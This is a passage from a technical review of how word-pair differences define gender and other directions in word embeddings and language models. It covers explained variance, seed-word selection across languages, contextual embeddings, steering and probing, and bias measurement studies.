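Shuffling a list of social-class pairs had the opposite effect, raising the share of variance that the first component explained. The original pairs were *rich*–*poor*, *richer*–*poorer*, *richest*–*poorest*, *affluence*–*poverty*, *affluent*–*impoverished*, *expensive*–*inexpensive*, *luxury*–*cheap* and *opulent*–*needy*. Antoniak and Mimno don't explain the increase, but their shuffled list offers a plausible reason. *Affluent*–*cheap* and *richest*–*inexpensive* subtract a word about prices from a word about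 people's wealth, while *luxury*–*poorest* and *expensive*–*poor* do the reverse. If the embedding separates people from prices more strongly than rich from poor, the first component of the shuffled pairs will be the contrast between people and prices. That component would have little to do with class, even though its higher share would make it look like a better class direction.

A high explained share therefore shows that the differences lie along a common line, but not what that line means. This problem is worst for lists without natural pairs, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For such lists, Antoniak and Mimno also found that the arbitrary order of the words could change the shares. The mean difference doesn't depend on how the words are paired, so their order doesn't affect it.

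### Explained share and similar sets

Antoniak and Mimno also generated artificial seed sets, each made of a random noun and its four nearest neighbours, and paired these sets with one another. They measured the similarity of two sets as the cosine between their mean vectors. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this similarity had a correlation of −0.67 with the share of variance explained by the first component, so more similar sets tended to have lower shares. Similarity accounted for about 45% of the variation in that share.

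Some of this follows from geometry. The first component's share is at least the squared length of the mean difference divided by the average squared length of the individual differences. If these are 0.3 and 0.6, the share is at least 50%. If the two sets move closer together, the squared length of the mean difference might fall to 0.1 while the pair-specific parts still contribute 0.3. The average squared length is then 0.4, and the minimum share falls to 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

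This makes the explained share a poor guide to choosing pairs. The words in a good gender pair are very similar because they differ in little except gender. Careless pairs can have a higher share because their words differ in more ways. Antoniak and Mimno compare two published lists meant to capture racial bias. One contains first names, and the other sets *slave*, *musician*, *runner*, *criminal* and *homeless* against words such as *manager*, *executive*, *redneck* and *farmer*. The second list has the higher explained share, even though its words are stereotypes about the groups and don't identify them.

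Their second score, coherence, has the same weakness. It ranks the whole vocabulary along the direction and measures how far apart the two seed sets are in the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Family terms such as *sister* and *brother* scored 0.909. A set containing *mile*, *yards* and *feet*, paired with one containing *example*, *instance* and *purposes*, scored 1.000 after rounding, although the contrast has no obvious meaning.

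van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study with their own code because the original code was not public. They confirmed that the correct gender pairs have a dominant first component and the shuffled pairs do not. In the shuffled version, *mother* and *boyfriend* fell at the same end of the first component, and gender words such as *her* appeared on the second. They also confirmed that feminine seed sets from different papers give different results.

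The link between similarity and explained share replicated less well. Antoniak and Mimno had plotted it only for Wikipedia but reported similar trends in their other corpora. In the replication it was again negative for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but close to zero or slightly positive for the two Goodreads corpora. This is geometrically possible because the share is a ratio, which need not fall if the pair-specific parts shrink along with the mean difference. The figure of −0.67 is therefore a result for one corpus, not a general rule. Coherence, by contrast, fell as similarity rose in all four corpora.

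van der Togt and colleagues could not reproduce the vocabulary sizes either. They counted 228,318 different words in the Wikipedia corpus, compared with 546,828 in the original paper, and their number is much closer to the corpus's official statistics. They also found inconsistent information about how rare a word had to be before Antoniak and Mimno excluded it, so they tried three thresholds. These discrepancies did not change the main findings.

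### Choosing the words

A seed word's other meanings can distort the gender direction or make it capture something other than gender. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) describe a Dutch example in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*. *Zij* means both "she" and "they", so the words furthest towards *zij* on the *hij*–*zij* direction were plural pronouns such as "we" and "their". *Haar* means both "her" and "hair". Translating the English pairs word for word would therefore have given a direction that has little to do with gender.

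A word can also influence the vectors of other words that contain it. Many Estonian occupation names, such as *jahimees* ("hunter"), end in *mees* ("man"). In the same embedding, the words closest to *mehelik* ("masculine") on its direction included unrelated words with the same ending, because the software builds vectors partly from sequences of letters.

Both words in a pair should be common, and about equally common. Rare words have noisier vectors, and Valentini and colleagues showed that a large gap in frequency can distort scores. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, only 0.1% of the scored words in the full vocabulary of a Wikipedia corpus had a reliability below 0.5, but this was about ten times the share among 10,000 common words. The frequencies should come from the corpus used to train the vectors rather than from English as a whole, because a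 word that is common in news articles may hardly occur in a collection of novels.

The two words should also have the same part of speech and grammatical form, so that their shared grammar cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. *She*–*he* meets this condition, while *she*–*boy* doesn't. *Her* is harder to match, since it corresponds to both *him* and *his*. The feminine list that Antoniak and Mimno took from one sociological study includes *her* twice, which would allow one pairing with *him* and one with *his*.

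Pronouns, family words and names have different weaknesses. English pronouns are frequent and have few other meanings, but a list made only of pronouns repeats nearly the same contrast. Family words add variety but can bring in any imbalance in how writers connect women and men with family life. Antoniak and Mimno cite a 2019 study of language models by Sedoc and Ungar, who found that names and pronouns can give different directions and that some directions represented age instead of gender.

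Dev and Phillips used names because many of the words with the largest projections on their gender direction were names. They left out names with another common meaning, such as *hope*, but their lists still include *carolina*, *victoria* and *jackson*, which are also places. An embedding trained on lower-case text has a single vector for both the name and the place.

They tested both kinds of direction by removing each one and then ranking occupations twice, once by similarity to the average feminine seed word and once by similarity to the average masculine one. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means the occupations are in the same order in both.

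| Direction removed | Correlation, tested with word pairs | Correlation, tested with names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| From word pairs | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| From names | 0.943 | 0.999 |

Each direction does best here on the test that uses its own words, although Dev and Phillips say that names often work better. The 0.999 is almost automatic because the direction from names is the difference between the two average name vectors, so removing it makes those averages identical. The more informative figures, 0.935 and 0.943, are nearly equal and come from tests whose words differ from those that define the direction.

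Names also reveal age and ethnicity. Dev and Phillips built another direction from names popular in the United States in the early 1900s and names that became popular later, and found that it correlated with words about age. *John*, *william* and *mary* are on both their gender list and their list of older names. A list that paired older men's names with recent women's names would mix age with gender, and adding more names chosen in the same way would not fix this. Their direction from Hispanic and European-American names was close to *latino* and *hispanic*, but also to *drugs* and *illegal*. Some Hispanic names were too rare in Wikipedia to have good vectors, so they had to consider frequency when choosing among them.

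### Averaged directions in social science

Sociologists had meanwhile begun using averaged differences to study culture. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) built directions for gender, class and race from pairs of opposites. They compared words' projections with survey answers, then traced how associations with gender and class changed in American texts over the 20th century. *Nurse* and *nanny* were towards the feminine end of their gender direction, and *engineer* and *lawyer* were towards the masculine end. Antoniak and Mimno report that Kozlowski and colleagues found that adding pairs improved the results only slightly. This agrees with the model of shared and pair-specific parts, in which most of the benefit comes from the first few pairs.

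Other researchers have since used word differences to measure properties such as danger, size and wealth. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, warn that this approach "does not always work well". When they combined seed words with people's ratings of where other words fall on the same scale, they predicted properties such as size, danger and formality much better, especially where seed words alone had failed.

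Ratings could also help with gender if the aim is to predict how people perceive words. But someone who wants to find out whether a newspaper stereotypes nurses can't use ratings of *nurse* to build the direction, because that would put the raters' stereotypes into the measure. Definitional pairs such as *she*–*he* avoid this circularity but give a noisier direction.

### The binary objection

Every list of feminine–masculine pairs treats gender as a line with two ends. Antoniak and Mimno warn that this can distort the view of the text and further entrench the categories. They accept that researchers sometimes simplify to measure a bias that would otherwise go unexamined, but ask them to evaluate and document the trade-off.

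A score of zero on *she* minus *he* doesn't show whether a word is unrelated to gender or related to it in a way that the pair doesn't contrast. A word with a cosine of 0.4 with both *she* and *he* scores zero, and so does a word with a cosine of zero with both. A word that writers use mainly about non-binary people could also score zero.

Larger defining sets, such as *latina*, *latino* and *latinx*, would be a partial remedy. But few such sets exist, and a newer word like *latinx* may be too rare in a corpus to have a reliable vector. Many uses of *they* are plural, so adding it to *she* and *he* would also introduce a difference between singular and plural.

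Comparing how a text treats women and men is still meaningful, even though not everyone is one or the other. The objection is a stronger argument against using names as seeds, because a list of women's names assumes that people called *Kelly* are women, whereas *she* shows how a writer refers to someone.

### Masculine and abstract words in Chinese

Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan asked whether words associated with men are more abstract than words associated with women. People rate *rock* as concrete because they can perceive a rock, and *justice* as abstract. In 12 English language models, the average correlation between a word's masculine score and its rated concreteness was −0.174, so masculine words tended to be more abstract. The researchers then repeated the analysis in other languages and reported how the result changed with the seed pairs.

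For Chinese, they used ratings of 23,961 two-character words by Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong and a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Chinese web pages and Wikipedia. Their direction is the mean difference, masculine minus feminine, so positive scores are masculine. The main list has five pairs, and a longer list adds five more.

| Pair | Correlation with this pair alone | Correlation with the other four main pairs |
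|---|---|---|
| *man*–*woman* | −0.108 | −0.088 |
| *boy*–*girl* | 0.004 | −0.132 |
| *male*–*female* | 0.139 | −0.168 |
| *father*–*mother* | −0.225 | −0.040 |
| *elder brother*–*elder sister* | −0.105 | −0.096 |
| *son*–*daughter* | −0.103 | added pair |
| *uncle*–*aunt* | −0.094 | added pair |
| *king*–*queen* | −0.137 | added pair |
| *Mr*–*Ms* | −0.332 | added pair |
| *grandfather*–*grandmother* | −0.058 | added pair |

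The correlation is −0.111 with all five main pairs and −0.193 with all ten pairs. Using the first principal component of the ten gives −0.191. Spoken Mandarin uses the same syllable, *tā*, for "he" and "she", but writers have used different characters for them since the 20th century. The written pronoun pair alone gives −0.266, and substituting this pair for *elder brother*–*elder sister* in the main list gives −0.168.

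The sign of the correlation is fairly certain, because it is negative for every combination of several pairs. Its size is much less certain. The reported 95% confidence interval for the five pairs runs from −0.123 to −0.098, but it reflects only the uncertainty from the limited number of rated words. Dropping *father*–*mother* changes the correlation to −0.040, and adding five pairs changes it to −0.193, both far outside the interval.

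The correlation is stronger with ten pairs than with five mainly because the added pairs have stronger correlations of their own, averaging −0.145. *Mr*–*Ms* accounts for almost half of that average. The five main pairs average −0.059 individually, and combining them gives a correlation 1.9 times as large, probably because some of their noise cancels. All ten pairs average −0.102, and combining them also gives a correlation 1.9 times as large, which suggests that the change from five pairs to ten didn't come from a less noisy direction.

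*Mr*–*Ms* is also one of the least suitable pairs. *Xiānsheng*, "Mr", can also mean "teacher" or "master", and Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan point out that the words at the masculine end include "to write books" and "posthumous works". The most extreme word at the feminine end in their table is *nánshì*, "gentleman". *Nánshì* is closer than *xiānsheng* in form and use to *nǚshì*, "Ms" or "lady", so this direction partly contrasts modern polite terms with scholarly language. The pair is not in the main list, so the −0.111 does not depend on it.

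Other single pairs have similar problems. *Male*–*female* gives the opposite sign because the Chinese words are common in medical writing, so the masculine end consists largely of terms for male anatomy and sexual disorders, many of them concrete. For *grandfather*–*grandmother*, the five most "feminine" words mean "colleague", "turntable", "embezzle", "pump water" and "secret signal". Averaging reduces such pair-specific effects but doesn't remove them, contrary to what Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan say. Each pair still supplies a fifth of the main direction, as the result without *father*–*mother* shows.

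They also checked the direction on gender pairs that were not in the list, such as *husband*–*wife* and *prince*–*princess*. The five-pair direction put the masculine word on the masculine side of its partner in all 18 pairs, and the ten-pair direction did so in 17. The correlations were stronger with ratings of 3,782 words by speakers from mainland China, at −0.189 for five pairs and −0.226 for ten. The finding does not depend on the Hong Kong raters, but the new ratings can't correct an error in the direction, because both analyses use the same direction.

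The most feminine words on the five-pair direction include words for women, such as "young married woman" and "beautiful woman". The most masculine words include "eldest brother", but also "luck", "how", "numerical value" and "to find a way". Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan interpret this as an association between men and reasoning. Another possibility is that writers often use masculine words for people in general, so the direction partly runs from text specifically about women to text about anything else. The plural pronoun written with the masculine character, which can refer to mixed groups, is among the five most masculine words on the ten-pair direction. This usage is itself a kind of gender bias, but it would not mean that writers associate abstract ideas with men in particular. All the pairs may share this asymmetry, so neither their agreement nor adding more pairs can distinguish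 the two explanations.

The results from other languages provide another check on the explained share.

| Language | Correlation, five pairs | Range when one of the five is left out | Correlation, ten pairs | First component's share, ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | −0.268 | −0.339 to −0.148 | −0.292 | 43% |
| Estonian | −0.124 | −0.165 to −0.052 | −0.141 | 34% |
| Chinese | −0.111 | −0.168 to −0.040 | −0.193 | 29% |
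| Persian | −0.194 | −0.188 to −0.170 | −0.208 | 26% |

Dutch has the highest explained share but the widest range, and Persian has the lowest share and the narrowest range. Four languages with different embeddings are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a high share doesn't guarantee a stable result. In Dutch, using only the seemingly obvious pair *man*–*woman* gives a correlation of 0.239, which reverses the main finding and would have led a researcher to conclude that masculine words are more concrete.

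### A checking procedure

These studies suggest the following steps for anyone who builds a direction from word pairs.

1. Choose the pairs before seeing the results, and record the reason for each one. Look up how often each word occurs in the corpus and read some of the sentences that contain it, since a dictionary won't show which of its meanings is most common there.

2. Check that the direction puts the words of other gender pairs in the right order. This catches serious mistakes, but it is an easy test because such words are strongly gendered. The Chinese direction passed it perfectly even though its correlation with concreteness depended heavily on one pair.

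3. Leave out one pair at a time and recompute the final result, not just the direction. In the model of shared and pair-specific parts with *r* = 0.5, leaving out one pair turns a five-pair direction by only about 11 degrees and a ten-pair direction by 6, although these directions are 24 and 18 degrees away from the shared one. Leaving out single pairs therefore reveals an influential pair but understates the total error.

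4. Replace the whole list with a different one, preferably of another type, such as family words in place of pronouns. In the same model, two independent lists of ten pairs give directions about 25 degrees apart. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the words chosen.

5. If the direction is a principal component, shuffle the partners many times and compare the explained shares. A single random shuffle of ten pairs leaves one pair correctly matched on average, and the shuffle by Antoniak and Mimno left two. If the share stays the same or rises, the correct matching is not what makes it high. This step is unnecessary for the mean difference.

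6. Read the most extreme words at both ends, for the full list and for each pair. This takes a few minutes and can reveal errors that none of the numerical scores would show. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan had already left the ambiguous Dutch pronouns out of their main list, and the extreme words confirmed that *hij*–*zij* is not a gender direction.

7. Publish every list and the result it gave, including those that disagree. Antoniak and Mimno found several papers that did not make clear which seed set belonged to which experiment, and one whose full list they could not find at all. Their own paper includes the shuffled lists, which is why readers can see that two of the pairs stayed together, but it left out some of the settings, and van der Togt and colleagues had to ask for them by email.

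## Paired differences in language models, 2019 to 2026

A word embedding contains one vector for *plumber*, whatever sentence the word appears in. ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, use the surrounding words to compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, called a contextual embedding. BERT first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. In the standard version, twelve successive layers then update every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. *Bank* therefore has one vector in "she sat on the river bank" and a different one in "she asked the bank for a loan".

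*She* minus *he* has no fixed value in a model whose word vectors depend on context. A researcher has to choose the sentences, the layer, and the token whose vector to read. Researchers therefore replace the seed pair with a pair of sentences or prompts that differ in gender.

### One template, step by step

1. Write two sentences that differ only in gender, such as "She is a plumber" and "He is a plumber".
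2. Run both through the model and save the vector of one token at one layer. At *she* and *he*, the vectors differ partly because the words themselves do. At *plumber*, the word is the same in both sentences, so any difference comes from the context. In models that read only from left to right, as most chatbots do, the token has to come after the pronoun, because the pronoun can't affect earlier tokens.
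3. Subtract the masculine vector from the feminine one.
4. Repeat with other jobs, other templates and other seed pairs, such as "My mother is a nurse" and "My father is a nurse".
5. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1.
6. Check the direction on sentence pairs that were not used to compute it.

This example uses invented two-dimensional vectors for the job word.

| Job word | After *she* | After *he* | Difference |
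|---|---|---|---|
| *plumber* | (−0.1, 0.9) | (−0.5, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.1) |
| *nurse* | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.4, −0.1) |

The average difference is (0.4, 0), so the gender direction is (1, 0). Each job's stereotype cancels in the subtraction because the same word appears on both sides, but it still affects the scores. *Plumber* scores −0.1 even after *she*, and *nurse* scores 0.2 even after *he*, although changing the pronoun shifts both words by the same amount.

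### Age and names in place of gender

Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, examined what different word lists capture in ELMo and BERT, which give a word a different vector each time it occurs. They took every occurrence of *man* and *woman* in a set of sentences and computed the principal components of all the vectors. In ELMo, the first component separated the two words cleanly. When they added *boy* and *girl*, it separated adults from children. When they added *Mary* and *John* instead of *boy* and *girl*, it separated names from ordinary nouns.

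These results depend on how Sedoc and Ungar computed the components. They pooled the vectors of all the words without subtracting one member of each pair from the other. In the earlier invented example of *mother*, *father*, *girl* and *boy*, pooling also picked out age, and subtracting within pairs removed it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against pooling but weaker evidence against using *girl*–*boy* as a seed pair.

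Sedoc and Ungar's finding about *male* and *female* is harder to attribute to pooling, since it involves only one pair. ELMo's vectors for *man* and *woman* separated well on the first two components of *John* and *Mary*, but not on the first two components of *male* and *female*. They point out that writers mostly use *male* and *female* for animals or for people in unexpected roles, as in "male model". Bolukbasi and colleagues had suspected the same problem in 2016, when this pair did worst on stereotypical words.

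Sedoc and Ungar process pronouns, names and other groups separately to avoid mixing different kinds of words, then combine the results. They also shrink directions by varying amounts. If the word vectors have a mean squared projection of σ on a principal component, the method multiplies that component by *a*/(σ + *a*), where *a* is a constant the user chooses. With *a* = 1, it shrinks a component with σ = 9 to a tenth of its size and one with σ = 1 to half. The evidence that this works better consists of plots of a few words, such as *career* and *family*, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

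### Sentences from real text

In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) extended the 2016 method to whole sentences. They searched five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, film reviews and dialogue from *Friends*, for sentences containing a gendered word. They swapped the word for its counterpart to make a matched pair, computed a vector for each sentence with BERT or ELMo, and found the principal components. Then they subtracted from each new sentence's vector its projection onto the subspace spanned by those components. They skipped equalising because nobody can list all the sentences that would need it.

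To measure bias, they used six association tests adapted from WEAT, in which an effect size of 0 means no bias. The average absolute effect size in BERT was 0.354. It fell to 0.298 with a direction estimated from simple templates such as "This is a man", and to 0.256 with the varied sentences. The tests use simple templates, which should have favoured the first method, so the advantage of varied sentences is more convincing than its size suggests. But the average hides an overcorrection on one test of career and family words, where the effect size went from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger bias in the opposite direction.

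The formula that Liang and colleagues print for the subspace subtracts the mean of all masculine sentences from each masculine sentence, and the mean of all feminine sentences from each feminine one. This centring is a problem because, taken literally, it removes the average gender difference and leaves only the variation among sentences of the same gender. The paper's pseudocode has a different subscript, which could refer to the midpoint of each matched pair, as in the 2016 method.

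They also varied the number of templates. With more sentences from Wikipedia, the remaining bias tended to fall and varied less from one selection of sentences to another. However, more templates can't replace more seed pairs. Suppose a quarter of the squared length of a typical difference is shared by all sentence pairs, a quarter is specific to the seed pair, a quarter to the template, and a quarter to the combination of the two. Averaging one seed pair over 1,000 templates gives a cosine of 0.71 with the shared direction, because the part specific to the seed pair never cancels. Averaging ten seed pairs over 100 templates each takes the same number of sentence pairs and gives 0.95.

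### Word pairs at a model's output

Word pairs also have a more direct use in large language models. To predict the next word, a model compares a vector λ(*x*) for the text so far with an output vector γ(*y*) for each word *y* in its vocabulary. The probability of *y* is proportional to the exponential of their dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use this to connect paired differences with a model's predictions. Dividing one word's probability by another's cancels everything the two have in common, so

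log [ P(*queen* | *x*) / P(*king* | *x*) ] = λ(*x*) · (γ(*queen*) − γ(*king*)).

This relationship follows exactly from how the model computes probabilities. GloVe's vectors have nearly the same relationship to neighbouring words, but only approximately.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts such as gender or language as directions. For word pairs, this implies that *queen* minus *king* is parallel to *woman* minus *man*. Park and colleagues tested this for 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They estimated each concept's direction as the scaled average of its pair differences, and compared each pair with a direction computed from the other pairs. For 26 concepts, including gender, true pairs were substantially more aligned with the direction than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

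Park and colleagues measured alignment with cosines in a rescaled space, because a model's predictions don't determine the angles between its vectors. Suppose the output difference for gender is (1, 0) and the one for English and French is (0, 1). Adding the second coordinate of every output vector to its first turns these into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.71. If we also subtract the first coordinate of every context vector from its second, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the predictions. The rescaling uses the covariance of the output vectors to make concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, roughly perpendicular. Their theory allows several rescalings, and they chose the simplest.

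They then used the gender direction to change the model's predictions. The most likely next word after "Long live the" was *king*. Adding a small multiple of the rescaled direction to the context vector changed it to *Queen*, and adding a larger multiple changed it to *queen*. In a related test, the same change raised the odds of *queen* against *king* without affecting the odds of *King* against *king*, so it affected gender but not capitalisation.

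The theory assumes that the words in each pair differ only in the concept, but real seed pairs differ in other ways too. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that a single pair can correspond to several concepts, and that concepts such as truthfulness have no word pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly notes that researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite.

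### Averages, components and classifiers

For concepts without word pairs, researchers use pairs of prompts or answers. For example, they can find a direction for refusing requests by comparing a model's vectors for a question followed by a refusal with its vectors for the same question followed by a compliant answer. They can then make refusals more or less common by adding the direction to the model's vectors while it writes, a method called steering.

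Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the best single vector for this purpose in one sense. If *d* is the difference for a randomly chosen pair and μ is the mean difference, then for any vector *v*

average of ‖*d* − *v*‖² = average of ‖*d* − μ‖² + ‖μ − *v*‖².

Only the last term depends on *v*, and it is zero when *v* = μ. Adding μ therefore brings the negative examples as close as possible to their positive partners on average. This result is about distances between vectors, so experiments are needed to test whether adding μ also produces the best behaviour.

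Im and Li ran that test on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth seeking. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy across the behaviours was 75% with the mean difference, 57% with a classifier's direction, and 53% with the first principal component of the differences.

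The result for the principal component is weak evidence about the 2016 method. Im and Li write that the component is undefined when all the differences are identical, because there is then no variance. This is true only if the software centres the differences by subtracting their mean. Im and Li's test seems to have done this, which would explain why the component's accuracy was close to chance.

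Other recent work avoids this problem, sometimes without explaining it. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers "Center PCA", which subtracts each pair's midpoint as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. It also offers "Diff PCA", which works on the differences directly and so fails if the software centres them. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random before computing the components. This brings the mean difference close to zero, so centring does little harm. With 100 pairs, it removes about 1% of the squared signal on average.

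Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, made a fairer comparison by using uncentred principal components. He tested 17 concepts, such as formality and deception, in six language models. He scored each direction by the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. When both directions came from the same layer, the mean difference scored only 0.007 or 0.0045 higher than the principal component, depending on which layer he used. The two directions usually had a cosine of about 0.99.

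The mean difference and the principal component diverged when the pairs varied more in other ways than in the concept itself. Henry reports that the mean difference outperformed the principal component by an average of 0.139 in the 26 of 204 cases where the cosine between the two directions was below 0.90. The principal component's disadvantage did not shrink between 10 and 200 pairs, so a shortage of data didn't cause it. The exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful, because his subgroup averages imply an overall gap of 0.028, several times the figures he gives for the whole set.

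Classifiers trained on the same examples detected concepts better. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, averaged 0.998, compared with 0.965 for the mean difference. Most of the gap came from a few concepts, including deception and causation. In the 54 of 102 cases where the mean difference reached 0.99, logistic regression scored only 0.002 higher.

The classifier may be better at detecting gender but not at steering. Suppose feminine and masculine sentences differ by (1, 1) on average, and sentences of the same gender have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Linear discriminant analysis, a type of classifier, here divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance. This gives the direction (0.25, 1), which relies mainly on the second, less noisy coordinate. But turning a typical masculine sentence into a typical feminine one requires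 moving it equally along both coordinates.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models from different companies. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% stronger steering effect than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they estimated the direction from the same kind of text that they steered.

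### How many pairs, and which layer

Henry also measured how stable mean differences are. He split the sentence pairs for a concept into two halves, computed a direction from each, and fitted the cosine between them with the formula

cosine = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of pairs and *c* is a constant for each model and concept. The model of shared and pair-specific parts gives the same formula for two independent lists, with *c* = (1 − *r*)/*r*. His constants can therefore be converted into *r*, the cosine between two single differences.

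| Source of the pairs | *c* | Implied *r* | Pairs needed for a cosine of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with *r* = 0.5, as in the earlier examples | 1 | 0.5 | 19 |
| Sentence pairs in GPT-2 | 3.3 | 0.23 | 63 |
| Sentence pairs in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), median concept | 49 | 0.02 | 931 |

Differences within sentence pairs are much less parallel than differences within the ten word pairs in Google's embedding. Ten pairs would be far too few in either language model. Henry estimates that the concepts requiring the most pairs in Gemma 2 would need about 1,300 to 1,500, although he extrapolated this from a fitted curve. He recommends running the split-half check before using a direction in a new model. The check takes little effort because it requires no new data.

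The direction also depends on the layer. Across 29 models, Henry compared the directions at the beginning and end of each stretch of layers in which a concept became most distinct. Their average cosine was 0.285, whereas noise in the estimates alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97. A gender direction from one layer can therefore be nearly useless at another. Directions from later layers tended to work better, but he found no evidence for a single best layer.

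As in word embeddings, adding more pairs can't remove an error that all of them share. In the multiple-choice data that Im and Li used, the two members of a pair end in different answer letters. If the desired answer were always A, the mean difference would include the contrast between A and B, and the split-half check would not reveal it. Swapping the letters in half of the pairs would remove that contrast from the mean.

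### Grammatical gender in Spanish and French

In Spanish, *luna* ("moon") is feminine and *sol* ("sun") is masculine, whatever people associate with either. A gender direction in a Spanish model can mix this grammatical gender with the gender of people. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (June 2026), Xiao and Li tried to isolate the grammatical part so they could remove it and keep the rest.

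The study uses 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns for inanimate things, half masculine and half feminine. Each noun appears in ten neutral templates and in sentences from Wikipedia. The vectors come from the final layer of BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R for both languages. Nouns such as *luna* ("moon") have no counterpart in the other gender, so the study compares groups of nouns without pairing them.

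Xiao and Li estimated the direction in three ways. The centroid method takes the difference between the two group means, as Schmidt did in 2015. The second method, a linear support vector machine, finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups, and the third is linear discriminant analysis. After removing each direction, they measured how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns had disappeared, and how much of the gap remained within 100 pairs of job titles per language, such as *actor* and *actriz*. The trade-off score is the geometric mean of the two measurements, but they prefer the harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance more.

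| Method | Noun gap removed | Job-title gap kept | Trade-off, geometric | Trade-off, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.615 | 0.578 |

The centroid has clearly the best results, but if the gap in the first column is a difference between group averages, that measure favours the centroid by design, because removing the centroid direction makes those averages equal. Xiao and Li tested on nouns they had not used for the estimate, but this makes little difference because the means hardly change with thousands of nouns per language. Removing a classifier's direction usually leaves part of the mean difference. Discriminant analysis kept the most of the job-title gap partly because it removed so little.

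They conclude that templates give a purer direction than natural sentences. When the centroid was used without weighting the nouns, templates removed slightly more of the noun gap than Wikipedia sentences in all six combinations of language and model, by 0.007 to 0.016. But on the harmonic score, templates were better in three combinations and Wikipedia sentences in the other three. The choice seems to matter little here. It mattered more for Liang and colleagues, who needed a direction that worked in many kinds of sentence.

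### Explicit gender and a model's behaviour

If contextual vectors reflect the sentence, the vector for *plumber* should look feminine in "She is a plumber". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove tested this in *Is She Even Relevant?* (May 2026), using a BERT model they trained on 508 Dutch books. They collected vectors of gendered words such as *koning* ("king") and *koningin* ("queen") from real sentences and trained a linear support vector machine to separate the masculine vectors from the feminine ones. It classified more than 92% correctly, and they used its direction as the gender direction.

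They then wrote 5,148 sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber") and checked whether the job word fell on the side of the subject's gender. The word did in 82.5% of the sentences that matched gender stereotypes, as judged by Dutch employment statistics, and in 43.7% of those that went against them.

Many Dutch job titles have an unmarked form, which can refer to anyone, and a feminine form with its own ending. Converting the reported accuracies into the share of job words on the feminine side shows that the subject contributed little.

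| Job word | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male job, unmarked form | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly female job, unmarked form | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly male job, feminine form | not tested | 83% |
| Mostly female job, feminine form | not tested | 97% |

A word's projection can keep the same sign even if its vector moves, as *plumber* did in the invented example. But the unmarked words for mostly female jobs fell on both sides of zero, so a large shift would have changed the sign of many of them. The subject's gender apparently had little effect along this direction.

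Klein and colleagues built their direction from words that are themselves gendered, but the model could record the gender of the person a job word refers to along another direction, where context may have had more effect. Subtracting the vector of *loodgieter* after a male subject from its vector after a female subject, as in the template procedure, would show whether the model does this. The model is also small, trained on about 26 million words of text, so larger models may use context better.

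Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they measured representations, not how the model uses them. BERT could choose the right pronoun for a female plumber by using the vector of *vrouw*, even if *loodgieter* scores as masculine. A score on a gender direction therefore can't be taken to predict behaviour unless someone has tested the connection, for example by changing the vector and observing the output.

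In Park and colleagues' formula, the log odds of *She* against *He* as the next word exactly equal the dot product of the context vector and the difference between the two words' output vectors. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, measured these odds in four models, adding up the forms of each pronoun. After a sentence in which "someone" did something associated with one gender, such as shopping at a cosmetics store, the log odds shifted towards the stereotyped pronoun by 0.81 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. When the person had little to do with the gendered thing, such as only walking past the store, the shift was still 0.66, or 81% as large.

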